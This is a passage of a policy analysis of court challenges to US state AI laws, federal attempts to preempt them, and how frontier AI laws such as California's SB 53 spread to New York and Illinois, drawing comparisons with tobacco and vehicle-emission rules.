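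Colorado's replacement law has no separate duties about discrimination, so most of what the two equal protection arguments challenged is gone. The vagueness claim could return, because companies may disagree about how much influence software must have on a decision before the new law applies. In the US Chamber of Commerce's comments on the draft rules, Crenshaw asked the state to narrow a presumption about when software has that much influence, arguing that parts of the draft go beyond the statute. A company could also make that argument in court if the final rules keep the presumption.

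### A pause without a ruling

So far the case has affected Colorado's law through an agreement between the parties, which Magistrate Judge Chung (2026) approved on 27 April in *Minute Order*. The attorney general may not begin an investigation or enforcement action over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction (an order blocking a law while a case continues). The agreement also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session, including the one signed in May. xAI does not have to file its request until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules.

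The rules were still in draft on 26 October, when Colorado held the public hearing announced in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). If the state adopted them on 15 December, xAI's request would be due by 12 January. If the judge then ruled on 12 March, the attorney general could never pursue violations from before 27 March, almost three months after the law's official start.

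It is also unclear which companies the order protects. Cooper and colleagues describe the agreement as protecting xAI, but the order forbids enforcement without limiting the ban to one company, so other businesses might reasonably rely on its wording.

Attorney General Phil Weiser agreed to all this. He was not a strong supporter of the 2024 law, and xAI quotes him calling it "really problematic" in August 2025. Whether a statute lasts depends a lot on the official who has to defend it, as well as on how hard it is to repeal. xAI gave up nothing for Weiser's agreement and did not have to prove any of its claims.

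### California's training data law

California's AB 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The law applies broadly, to developers of any size and to systems released since January 2022. The duty is light, but the statute lists 12 topics for the summary, including who owns the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, and when the developer collected them. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, notes that developers don't have to list individual works.

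xAI sued in December 2025, just before the duty began. It argues that California is compelling it to speak, that the required level of detail is vague, and that revealing its sources would amount to taking its trade secrets without payment. In early March 2026 District Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he faulted the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

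California could still lose the case. The judge wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", as MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reported. A preliminary injunction requires a likelihood of success, so a company can be denied one and still win later. The law firm Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* also notes that the judge did not declare the law constitutional.

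On appeal, xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny. *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (Moreno, 2026) quotes the company's brief, which called the judge's decision "flawed from top to bottom". California answers that the summaries are factual information about a product and that xAI has not named a particular secret it would have to publish. The law's open wording helps the state because its lawyers can promise to accept a general description. But that wording also worried one of the appeal judges, Danielle Forrest, who asked California's lawyer at the hearing on 18 November where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI found no decision as of 28 November.

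The case has attracted groups with an interest in future transparency laws. Although the Knight Institute exists to defend free speech, it filed a brief in support of disclosure, which it describes in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, an AI safety legal group, also filed on California's side, along with 28 scholars and civil society groups (*Brief of Amici Curiae*, 2026).

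### Deepfakes, narrow subjects and narrow tailoring

California's election deepfake laws covered a much narrower subject than AB 2013 but did much worse in court. AB 2839 let people sue over deceptive AI-made or altered content about candidates and elections, mainly in the 120 days before a vote. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris that imitated her voice, challenged the law in September 2024. Two weeks later, District Judge John Mendez called it "a hammer instead of a scalpel" and blocked nearly all of it.

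The law had one subject and applied for a limited time, but it covered content that was merely likely to hurt a candidate's reputation or chances, which much political satire also tries to do. Parody was allowed only with a label in text as large as the largest text in the video, and on Kohls's video that label would have filled the screen. Mendez struck the law down in August 2025. He also ruled against AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label such content, because it conflicted with the federal law that protects platforms from liability for their users' posts.

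Narrow tailoring depends on how much of the speech covered by a law causes the harm the law is meant to prevent, rather than on how many topics the law covers. A law on every subject from elections to medicine could be well tailored if it punished only deliberate fraud. AB 2839 could have kept its subject and been better tailored by covering only fakes that misled people about when or where to vote.

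Minnesota's 2026 ban on AI nudification, which means using AI to add realistic nudity to a picture, carries penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. xAI challenged the ban in court, saying it restricts protected speech. Reuters' *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026) reports that the state defends it as narrowly tailored to the spread of sexual images made without consent. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), by a critic of both xAI and nudification apps, agrees with xAI that the law is not narrowly tailored.

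No court has decided who is right. xAI sued almost three months after the law was signed and asked for emergency relief three days before it took effect. According to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* on AI Challenge Watch, a site that tracks these cases, the judge refused an injunction mainly because of that delay and because xAI had not shown irreparable harm. She or a later court could still find the law too broad. In January 2025, another Minnesota judge refused to block the state's election deepfake law, partly because one of the challengers had waited more than a year. Both laws would count as having survived an early challenge, though neither survived because of how it was drafted.

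### Frontier AI laws

As of early December 2026, no one seems to have sued over the frontier AI laws of California, New York or Illinois. This is mildly encouraging for California's SB 53. xAI develops frontier models and has been quick to sue over other state laws, so the fact that it hasn't sued over SB 53 suggests that it finds the law tolerable or hard to attack. But the law has been in force for less than a year, and companies may be waiting for the ruling on AB 2013.

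SB 53 would do well on some of the tests. Its computing and revenue thresholds and its numerical definition of a catastrophe make it hard to challenge as vague. Many of the companies it covers are based in California, which weakens the argument that the state is regulating outsiders. If a judge struck down one duty, the whistleblower protections and the plan for a public computing cluster could easily continue without it.

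SB 53 is probably most vulnerable to a free speech challenge, because its main duties require companies to publish or report something. On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that California may make companies report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but for now may not make them report indirect emissions or the financial risks of climate change, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. Incident reports under SB 53 resemble the emissions reports the court allowed, since they describe something that happened. A framework on catastrophic risk is closer to a climate risk report, because it requires judgements about an uncertain future. California could reply that SB 53 lets each developer write its own framework and does not tell it what to conclude.

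SB 53's transparency duties were easier to pass than SB 1047's heavier requirements, but they could be harder to defend in court. Testing a model or securing it against theft costs a company much more than publishing a document, but a judge would be less likely to treat a testing or security requirement as compelled speech, because it regulates what the company does.

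## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Nobody seems to have sued over the frontier AI laws, but Congress could displace them without showing that they are unconstitutional. Since May 2025, members of Congress and the Trump administration have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws, but by early December 2026 they had not displaced any. The attempts are relevant to the argument about breadth because each one involved deciding which state laws to override and which to spare.

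### How preemption works

The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Congress can use this power through express preemption, in which a statute specifies the state laws it displaces. For example, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services". Bullock (2025) points out in *AI Federalism* that states could still license pilots, zone the land around airports and decide who pays for damaged luggage.

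Courts can also find that a federal law displaces a state law by implication. This happens when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what the federal one is meant to achieve. In 2000 the Supreme Court rejected a driver's claim under local law that her car should have had an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. Courts occasionally find federal regulation so thorough that it excludes state law from a whole field. They have read the Atomic Energy Act as barring states from regulating radiation safety at nuclear plants, although many other state laws about those plants survived.

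A federal override can set a floor, which displaces weaker state laws but lets states require more, or a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more.

A president cannot override a state law by executive order unless a statute gives him that power, and no statute does so for AI laws in general. He can direct the Justice Department to sue, but a judge has to find that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal law. He can also try to withhold federal money from states that keep their AI laws. Congress controls federal spending, however, so a state can argue that the president has added a condition Congress never approved.

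### The moratorium of 2025

The House passed the first override in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. It would have barred states and cities from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI for ten years, without putting federal rules in their place. R Street Institute's *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness* gives the main argument for such a sweeping override. More than 1,000 state and local AI measures were pending, and the institute feared that a costly patchwork of laws would put the United States behind China. Bullock replies that most such bills never pass and that the state AI laws then in effect placed no significant burden on companies.

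Supporters narrowed the moratorium as it moved through the Senate. They cut it to five years, tied it to new broadband money and exempted generally applicable laws, such as bans on fraud, that don't single out AI. In the last days, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a version that also exempted laws on children's online safety and on copying performers' voices, as long as they placed no undue burden on AI. Critics argued that this condition could cancel the exemption. Blackburn abandoned the deal, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

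That vote overstates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the effort, also voted for removal once it was clear he had lost. But the opposition was broad. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that state attorneys general, more than 260 state legislators and privacy groups had objected.

House Republican leaders tried again in November, this time through the annual defence bill, though they had not published a text when the push began. President Trump backed them and called for one federal standard. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, said that preemption without a federal standard would be "legislative malpractice" (Whitford, 2025, *Year-end AI law preemption push faces bipartisan opposition from states*). Republicans in some states also warned early on about the push. The leaders later dropped the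 idea from the bill. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* notes that some Republicans had wanted a compromise that spared state laws protecting children or preventing fraud.

### The executive order and the March framework

After attempts to override state AI laws failed in Congress, the president signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the order's two main tools. The first is a team of Justice Department lawyers whose only job is to contest state AI laws. The second is withholding part of a federal broadband programme's funding, the money not needed for building networks, from any state whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous".

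The order also asked officials to draft legislation but told them not to propose overriding otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data centres or states' own use of AI. These exemptions applied only to the proposed legislation, so they did not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law.

An earlier draft of the order criticised both Colorado's 2024 law and California's SB 53, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. The signed version named only the Colorado law. The Justice Department's first intervention against a state AI law was also in Colorado, where it relied on equal protection and did not claim preemption.

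In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The privacy group EPIC answered that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The FTC's argument is weak in practice because a policy statement does not bind a court. Colorado had also replaced its law almost seven weeks before the FTC sought comments.

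MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* reports that the White House also directly pressed Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah. The Utah bill the White House opposed would have required frontier developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, so it would have covered few companies and imposed fairly light duties on them.

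Despite this pressure, states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order, Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*. State lawmakers had moved to more targeted bills, but Levy links that change to governors who had vetoed or derailed broader bills as too onerous for the industry.

On 20 March 2026 the White House published its legislative framework, in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework only made recommendations, so it did not override any state laws. Its main effect was to move the argument back to Congress, where any override outside a budget bill would need 60 Senate votes to end debate. In late 2025 that meant winning over seven Democrats.

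### Two House bills

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had supported the moratorium. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Trahan joined him after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software weaknesses better than any before it. Trahan accepted a three-year override of state laws in exchange for federal safety rules.

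The federal rules closely resembled the state frontier laws, and Bullock finds that the draft took some transparency duties almost word for word from SB 53. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents, and hire outside auditors, starting within a year of enactment and then every six months. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a federal agency would license these auditors, and developers would have to give them unredacted records.

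The draft was stronger than the state laws in some respects. Illinois requires audits, but its statute describes the auditors only in general terms and creates no licensing system. Bullock expects developers to pick undemanding auditors unless a regulator sets standards. The draft was weaker than the New York and Illinois laws on incident reporting, since it allowed 15 days to report most incidents, as California does, while those states allow 72 hours.

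In exchange, states could not have enforced any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. The draft exempted generally applicable laws and laws about how companies offer or use AI after releasing it. Trahan's office confirmed that the draft would override California's training data law, AB 2013, and part of a California law on watermarks, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The office preferred to say that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, though the text made no such distinction. State attorneys general could still have enforced the new federal duties.

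Bullock thinks courts would have read the override more widely than its sponsors suggested. Its scope would depend on whether judges looked at what a state law says or at what it makes companies do. In 2012 the Supreme Court considered California's ban on selling meat from pigs too sick or injured to walk. A federal law kept states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the Court held that it displaced the ban because restricting sales in effect regulated slaughterhouses.

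The same reasoning could apply to a state law that forbids companies to offer minors a chatbot that encourages self-harm. The law regulates what companies offer, but if the only reliable way to comply is to retrain the model, a judge might treat it as a rule about development. For this reason, Bullock is unsure whether the draft would have displaced chatbot laws such as Idaho's. He thinks it would almost certainly have displaced Colorado's 2026 law and some California rules on automated decisions. The Future of Privacy Forum is less definite, but agrees that many state laws do not separate development from use.

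In July the same sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar new state duties on AI developers only in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It explicitly keeps state protections for minors, rules for businesses that use AI, and states' own purchasing rules. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) says the bill is aimed at the largest developers, and one sponsor, Scott Franklin, says coverage depends on how much a company spends on AI research and development.

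| Attempt | State laws it would displace | State laws it would spare | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May–July 2025 | Nearly all laws aimed at AI | Generally applicable laws, and some child safety laws in a late version | The Senate removed it |
| Defence bill, November 2025 | State AI laws, with no text published at first | Undecided | Republicans dropped it |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly, but "onerous" laws face lawsuits and lost funding | Child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI, in the planned legislation only | In force, with no court ruling against a state law |
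| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws at odds with a "minimally burdensome" standard | The order had asked for the same exemptions | Congress has not enacted it |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" AI development, for three years | Generally applicable laws and laws on use after release | The sponsors introduced a narrower bill |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Protections for minors, rules for users of AI, state purchasing and generally applicable laws | Trahan wants it to spare stronger state laws |

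### Whether broad or narrow laws are the target

The executive branch has mostly attacked Colorado's broad law, with the Utah bill as the main exception, while the House bills would displace the narrow frontier laws. A narrow frontier law can also provoke political opposition. The article on the defence bill says that an industry-backed political group made Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier law, its prime target for defeat in 2026.

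Congress may have chosen the frontier laws because they are easy to replace. They cover one subject in fairly precise wording, so drafters can describe them in a preemption clause and copy their duties into a federal bill. To replace Colorado's law, Congress would have to agree on national rules for AI in hiring, lending and housing. A narrow law may therefore be more likely to be preempted than a broad one, but its duties may also be more likely to continue in federal law. If the FRONTIER Act passed, it could displace three frontier laws, but developers would still have to publish frameworks and report incidents.

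The greater loss might be the laws that states have not written yet. The June draft would have blocked new rules on AI development for three years, and Bullock expects states to want stronger ones in that time as models improve. He also worries that Congress would find it hard to strengthen its own law later, since states have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has.

Negotiators have repeatedly tried to spare child safety laws, probably more because these laws are popular than because they are narrow. Child safety laws vary in breadth, and Governor Newsom vetoed one chatbot bill because he thought it was too broad. SB 53 covers far fewer companies than most chatbot laws, but negotiators did not try to spare it in any of these override attempts.

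### Support for sweeping and limited overrides

Breadth also matters for federal overrides. The moratorium had Republican sponsors and ended with a single vote in its favour. The June draft, which displaced less state law and added federal duties, had three sponsors from each party. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) concludes that any override will need bipartisan compromise, even with all three branches of government involved.

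The sponsors changed two things at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the extra support came from narrowing the override. Democrats may have joined because it displaced fewer state laws, or because it offered federal safety rules in return. The Airline Deregulation Act shows that Congress will sometimes override state rules without replacing them, as long as the override is confined to a subject legislators understand well.

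Groups representing industry, labour and civil society still opposed the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group, complained that the draft turned a floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling". Bullock predicted that most of the AI safety community, and some child safety advocates, would support the bill or stay neutral if it overrode only the state laws that it replaced with federal rules.

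The FRONTIER Act came close to that, but narrowing did not quickly win over more House members. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the same six sponsors who released the June draft and shows no action after the House sent the bill to committee. This is only weak evidence against Bullock's prediction, since an election was approaching and he was writing about advocacy groups.

Meanwhile, senators were discussing a bill with heavier duties. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report on talks among Cruz, the majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. It would also let the government block the release of some unsafe models and override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published any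 text, so nobody outside the talks could tell which state laws would survive.

The November elections made a sweeping override much less likely. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and the FRONTIER Act will lapse unless its sponsors reintroduce it. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws more protective than the federal one. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would presumably survive, because it is stricter than a 15-day deadline. It would be harder to judge whether Illinois's audit rule would survive if the federal rule required more frequent audits but the state rule covered something the federal one did not.

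A floor would also give developers less of the uniformity they want from a federal law, so they and the president would have less reason to support it. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out that new AI legislation has to survive a possible veto from an administration that favours light regulation. Unless two-thirds of both houses would override a veto, Democrats and the president must both accept the bill, and state laws stay in force if they cannot agree.

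### Smoking rules and vehicle standards

Tobacco companies used preemption against local governments before AI companies sought it against states. They found it hard to fight smoking rules city by city, so they backed weak statewide laws that barred cities from adopting stronger ones. Victor Crawford, a former tobacco lobbyist, said in 1995 that the industry could never win at the local level and had made preemption its first priority.

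The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 18 states in 2000 that blocked local smoking restrictions in government workplaces, private workplaces or restaurants, and 12 at the end of 2010. Legislatures removed some of these barriers. Nevada voters removed theirs through a ballot measure in 2006, and South Carolina's highest court ruled in 2008 that cities could restrict smoking. The fall from 18 to 12 is about 4% a year, close to the rate at which federal programmes change or end in their first decade. The number of states that blocked local rules on tobacco advertising or sales to minors hardly changed over the same period.

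This history supports the concern that a weak law with an override can hold back stronger rules for a long time. It also suggests that people fight hardest for the power to pass rules they notice in daily life, such as a ban on smoking in restaurants. Few voters would notice if their state lost the power to require safety audits of AI developers. The June draft's override would at least have expired after three years without a repeal.

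California's vehicle standards show how much the procedure for an override matters. The Clean Air Act bars states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles, but the EPA must normally grant California a waiver on request, and other states may then copy its rules. In 2025 Congress passed resolutions revoking three of these waivers, and President Trump signed them on 12 June. One waiver covered a requirement that all new cars sold in California be zero-emission or plug-in hybrid by 2035, and the other two covered heavy trucks.

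California and ten other states sued the same day. Congress had canceled the waivers using the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets it cancel recent agency rules with a simple majority in the Senate instead of 60 votes. The states argue that a waiver is not a rule, as the Government Accountability Office and the Senate's parliamentarian had also concluded. The federal government can answer that the 1996 law limits what courts may review, and that both houses and the president approved the resolutions. Truck makers then sued California to escape a 2023 agreement to follow its standards whatever happened to the waivers. In October 2025 a federal judge temporarily stopped the state from enforcing that agreement.

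The broadest of California's three vehicle rules affected almost everyone buying a new car, while the other two mainly affected truck makers and their customers. Congress revoked the federal waivers for all three together. The rules were vulnerable because California needed those waivers, which a bare majority could try to withdraw. State AI laws need no such waiver, so Congress cannot use the same procedure against them.

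## How rules spread between states and countries

Other states can adopt California's vehicle standards only while California holds a federal waiver, but they can copy its AI laws without permission. People who favour narrow rules expect governments to copy narrow rules more readily than broad ones, and New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws much like California's. The resemblance alone does not show that California's law spread, because legislatures can write similar laws independently.

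Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, found evidence for four ways in which one government's policy influences another's. In learning, a government adopts a policy because it has seen the policy work elsewhere. In competition, it acts, or refuses to act, because it fears losing business to a neighbour. In imitation, it copies a larger or more admired government without checking the results. In coercion, a more powerful government forces or pressures it to adopt a policy.

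### Telling copying from coincidence

Boushey (2012), in *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory and the Diffusion of Innovations*, used the timing of adoptions to distinguish copying from separate reactions to the same event for 81 American policies. The method comes from research on how new products spread. If M states could adopt a policy and N already have, then:

new adoptions per year = (a + b × N) × (M − N)

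Here *a* measures pressure from outside the group, such as a federal mandate or a shocking event, and *b* measures the influence of earlier adopters. With 50 states, *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.01, the number of adopters grows from one to about 10 after five years and 38 after ten, so the policy spreads slowly at first and then fast. With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0, about 32 states adopt the policy within five years and 43 within ten, so most adoptions come early.

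Three frontier AI laws are too few to show either pattern. Their wording is much better evidence of whether legislatures copied one another, because legislatures that react separately to the same event rarely write the same sentences.

### Which policies spread fastest

*The Role of Policy Attributes in the Diffusion of Innovations* (Makse and Volden, 2011) is the best-known test of whether a policy's features affect its spread. It applies the sociologist Everett Rogers's theory of how people take up inventions to 27 criminal justice policies in the US states between 1973 and 2002. Rogers expected an invention to spread faster if it was clearly better than what it replaced (relative advantage) and fitted existing habits (compatibility), and more slowly if it was hard to understand (complexity). Makse and Volden found that all three features affected the chance that a state would adopt a policy,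 how much states learned from one another, and how far the policy followed a geographical pattern.

Complexity is the closest of these features to breadth, but it is a poor proxy for it. A one-sentence ban on AI-made sexual images of children would bind everyone and be easy to understand, while California's SB 53 takes almost 6,900 words to regulate a handful of companies. Complexity is also less of an obstacle when a state can copy a text that someone else has already drafted and negotiated.

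Boushey similarly found that popular, simple policies spread faster than complex, costly regulation. Child protection laws, for example, tend to have wide support and little opposition, while tobacco companies and professional groups often resist rules aimed at them. He drew this contrast from a few illustrative policy areas, so the evidence is only suggestive. It also doesn't separate the effect of complexity from the effects of cost and popularity. An AI law could cover few companies and still spread slowly because it was expensive for them.

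Party politics now predicts which state will adopt a policy next better than any feature of the policies themselves that these studies measured. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, examined 602 state policies adopted from the 1950s to the 2010s. Until 2000, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a policy was whether nearby states already had. Since then, it has been whether states controlled by the same party had done so. The difference remained after DellaVigna and Kim accounted for similarities in voters' preferences.

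States' responses to Medicaid, the health insurance programme, have become more partisan. When the federal government first offered to help pay for it in the 1960s, a state's politics did not predict how soon it joined. When the Affordable Care Act offered even more generous terms for expanding it, Republican states held back, although a larger share of their people would have benefited.

DellaVigna and Kim describe patterns and do not claim to show what caused them. Their data also leave out the text of each law, so they cannot show whether broad and narrow versions spread differently. The findings are still a reason for caution about the frontier AI laws, because California, New York and Illinois all have Democratic governors and legislatures, and party may explain why they acted. Party explains less about which kind of law they chose, since Colorado is also Democratic and they did not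 adopt its 2024 law.

### Smoking bans, plain packets and a tobacco treaty

Tobacco rules have a much longer record. Shipan and Volden followed three kinds of anti-smoking policy in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. They found that cities learned from earlier adopters, considered whether they would lose business to nearby cities, imitated bigger cities and responded to pressure from their states. Imitation faded sooner than the other effects. Large cities were better at learning from others, worried less about losing business and were less likely to imitate.

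If a small town bans smoking in restaurants and the next town does not, restaurants in the first town may worry about losing smokers, who can drive a few miles to dinner. A rule's effect on local business may therefore influence its spread more than the number of businesses it covers.

In an earlier study (2006), Shipan and Volden found that local smoking bans made a statewide law more likely in states with well-staffed legislatures and strong health groups. In other states, local bans could make a statewide law less likely, apparently because they relieved the pressure on state legislators to act. Tobacco companies also persuaded many states to override local rules, which stopped the spread altogether.

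Australia's 2011 plain packaging law covered only tobacco packaging, but it was hard on tobacco companies. From December 2012 they had to sell every brand in the same drab brown packet, with large health warnings and the brand name in standard lettering. Tobacco companies challenged the law in Australia's High Court and lost in August 2012. In 2015 Philip Morris lost an arbitration case under an investment treaty. Honduras and three other countries took the dispute to the World Trade Organization, which ruled for Australia in 2018 and again on appeal in 2020.

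Ireland, Britain and France adopted similar rules in 2015 and 2016, and more than twenty countries now have them. New Zealand's government introduced a bill in 2014 but held it back while Australia's legal disputes continued, and parliament passed it in 2016. This is good evidence that New Zealand learned from Australia, although it mostly learned that the rule could survive in court. The rule's narrow subject may have helped, because other governments could see exactly what the judges had approved.

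But plain packaging has not spread to the United States, where free speech law has already made it hard to put picture warnings on cigarette packets. A narrow rule that fits one country's constitution may be unusable in another, a strong form of the compatibility problem Rogers described.

The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty is far broader. In force since 2005, it covers taxes, advertising, packaging, smoke-free places, smuggling and help for people who want to quit. It has 183 parties, many more than the number of countries that require plain packaging. The United States signed it in 2004 but has never ratified it.

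Joining the tobacco treaty was easier than carrying it out. In 2023 the World Health Organization counted only four countries (Brazil, Mauritius, the Netherlands and Turkey) that had put all its main recommended measures in place at the highest level. Steven Hoffman and colleagues reported in the BMJ in 2019 that the worldwide trend in cigarette consumption did not change significantly after governments adopted the treaty. In a 2017 study of 126 countries, Shannon Gravely and colleagues found that each additional key measure a country fully adopted was associated with a further fall in smoking of about 1.6 percentage points. The two studies' results are compatible if many governments joined the treaty but did little to carry it out.

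The broad treaty therefore did better by number of adopters, while plain packaging might have done better by number of fully adopted rules. The history of tobacco also suggests that broad agreements and narrow rules can help each other as well as compete. The treaty's guidelines recommended in 2008 that governments consider plain packaging, and Australia relied on them in defending its law.

### One text, three frontier AI laws

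New York and Illinois use the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53, and all three laws define a catastrophic risk in nearly the same words. An incident must cause harm on the scale that SB 53 sets and involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime committed by a model without meaningful human oversight; or a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

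In each state, large developers must publish a safety framework that covers the same ten topics. These include how they decide whether a model is dangerous, protect it from theft and manage the risks of using it inside the company. They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and normally send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. All three laws forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

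| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025; amendments on 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits in 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
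| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Statement of who owns the developer | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Agency in charge | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency |

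As of early December 2026, California's law is the only one of the three whose main duties have taken effect. The other two have influenced what developers prepare for, but nobody has had to comply with them yet.

The wording leaves little doubt that New York copied California. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats part of SB 53's explanation of why the law is needed. Both note that the major developers already publish safety frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that not all of them provide enough information. This explanation places no duty on anyone, so repeating it does not make compliance easier.

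Illinois borrowed from both New York and California. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* starts the 72-hour deadline when a developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, which is New York's phrase. Its whistleblower section closely follows California's. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) also describes the act as modelled on the other two states' laws.

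### What New York gave up

New York's first version was much more demanding. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), that version barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required a yearly outside audit. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it.

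The amendments dropped the release ban, the audits and the special whistleblower protections, and cut the penalties by 90%. They also replaced New York's definitions with California's. The original law had covered companies that spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. It also covered models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. The distillation provision could have reached cheap but powerful models, which California's text covers only if they cross its computing threshold.

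New York copied much of California's law but kept its own shorter deadline for incident reports. It also let its new office charge developers for the cost of running the law and write further rules, so the law could become more demanding without another vote in the legislature. California's emergency agency has no comparable general power to make rules.

In *The new frontier*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) call New York's change of course a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", meaning California's influence on other states' laws. CSIS, a Washington think tank, suggests in *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) that SB 53 created a "lock-in effect", in which other states moved quickly towards a less controversial version once California had passed it.

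Both versions of New York's law applied to a small group of frontier developers, although they defined the group differently. The version the state kept imposed much lighter duties. Narrow coverage was therefore not enough to make the original acceptable to the governor, which fits the history of SB 1047 in California.

New York and Illinois copied SB 53 before they could know whether it had made anyone safer, so learning from results cannot explain the copying. The law had been in force for only 12 weeks when Hochul signed the amendments, and California's first yearly summary of incidents is not due until January 2027. The two states could learn that a governor would sign the law and that developers had not sued, which is useful political information but little evidence of whether the policy works.

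Competition is also a weak explanation. A developer cannot avoid New York's law by moving its offices, because the law also applies to models that companies offer or operate there. The copying looks more like imitation combined with a wish for uniform rules. The Daily Herald reported that Governor JB Pritzker said at the signing in Illinois that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation". If several large states have the same rules, those rules can partly substitute for a federal law.

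### Where frontier bills stalled

Other states have considered the same model with less success. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists frontier bills in Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. The Massachusetts bill reproduces the California text. The Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah bills would also make developers publish plans to protect children. The Michigan bill, from Republican representative Sarah Lightner, combines transparency with outside audits, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). CSIS described the Massachusetts and Michigan bills as pending in June 2026.

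Utah's bill failed when the legislative session ended on 6 March. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, told Bloomberg Government that he was not discouraged and might return with a stronger version (*AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns*, 2026). The White House had opposed the bill, so coercion may have stopped the rules from spreading to Utah. But most bills fail anyway, and we can't tell from one failure whether Utah would have passed the bill without that opposition.

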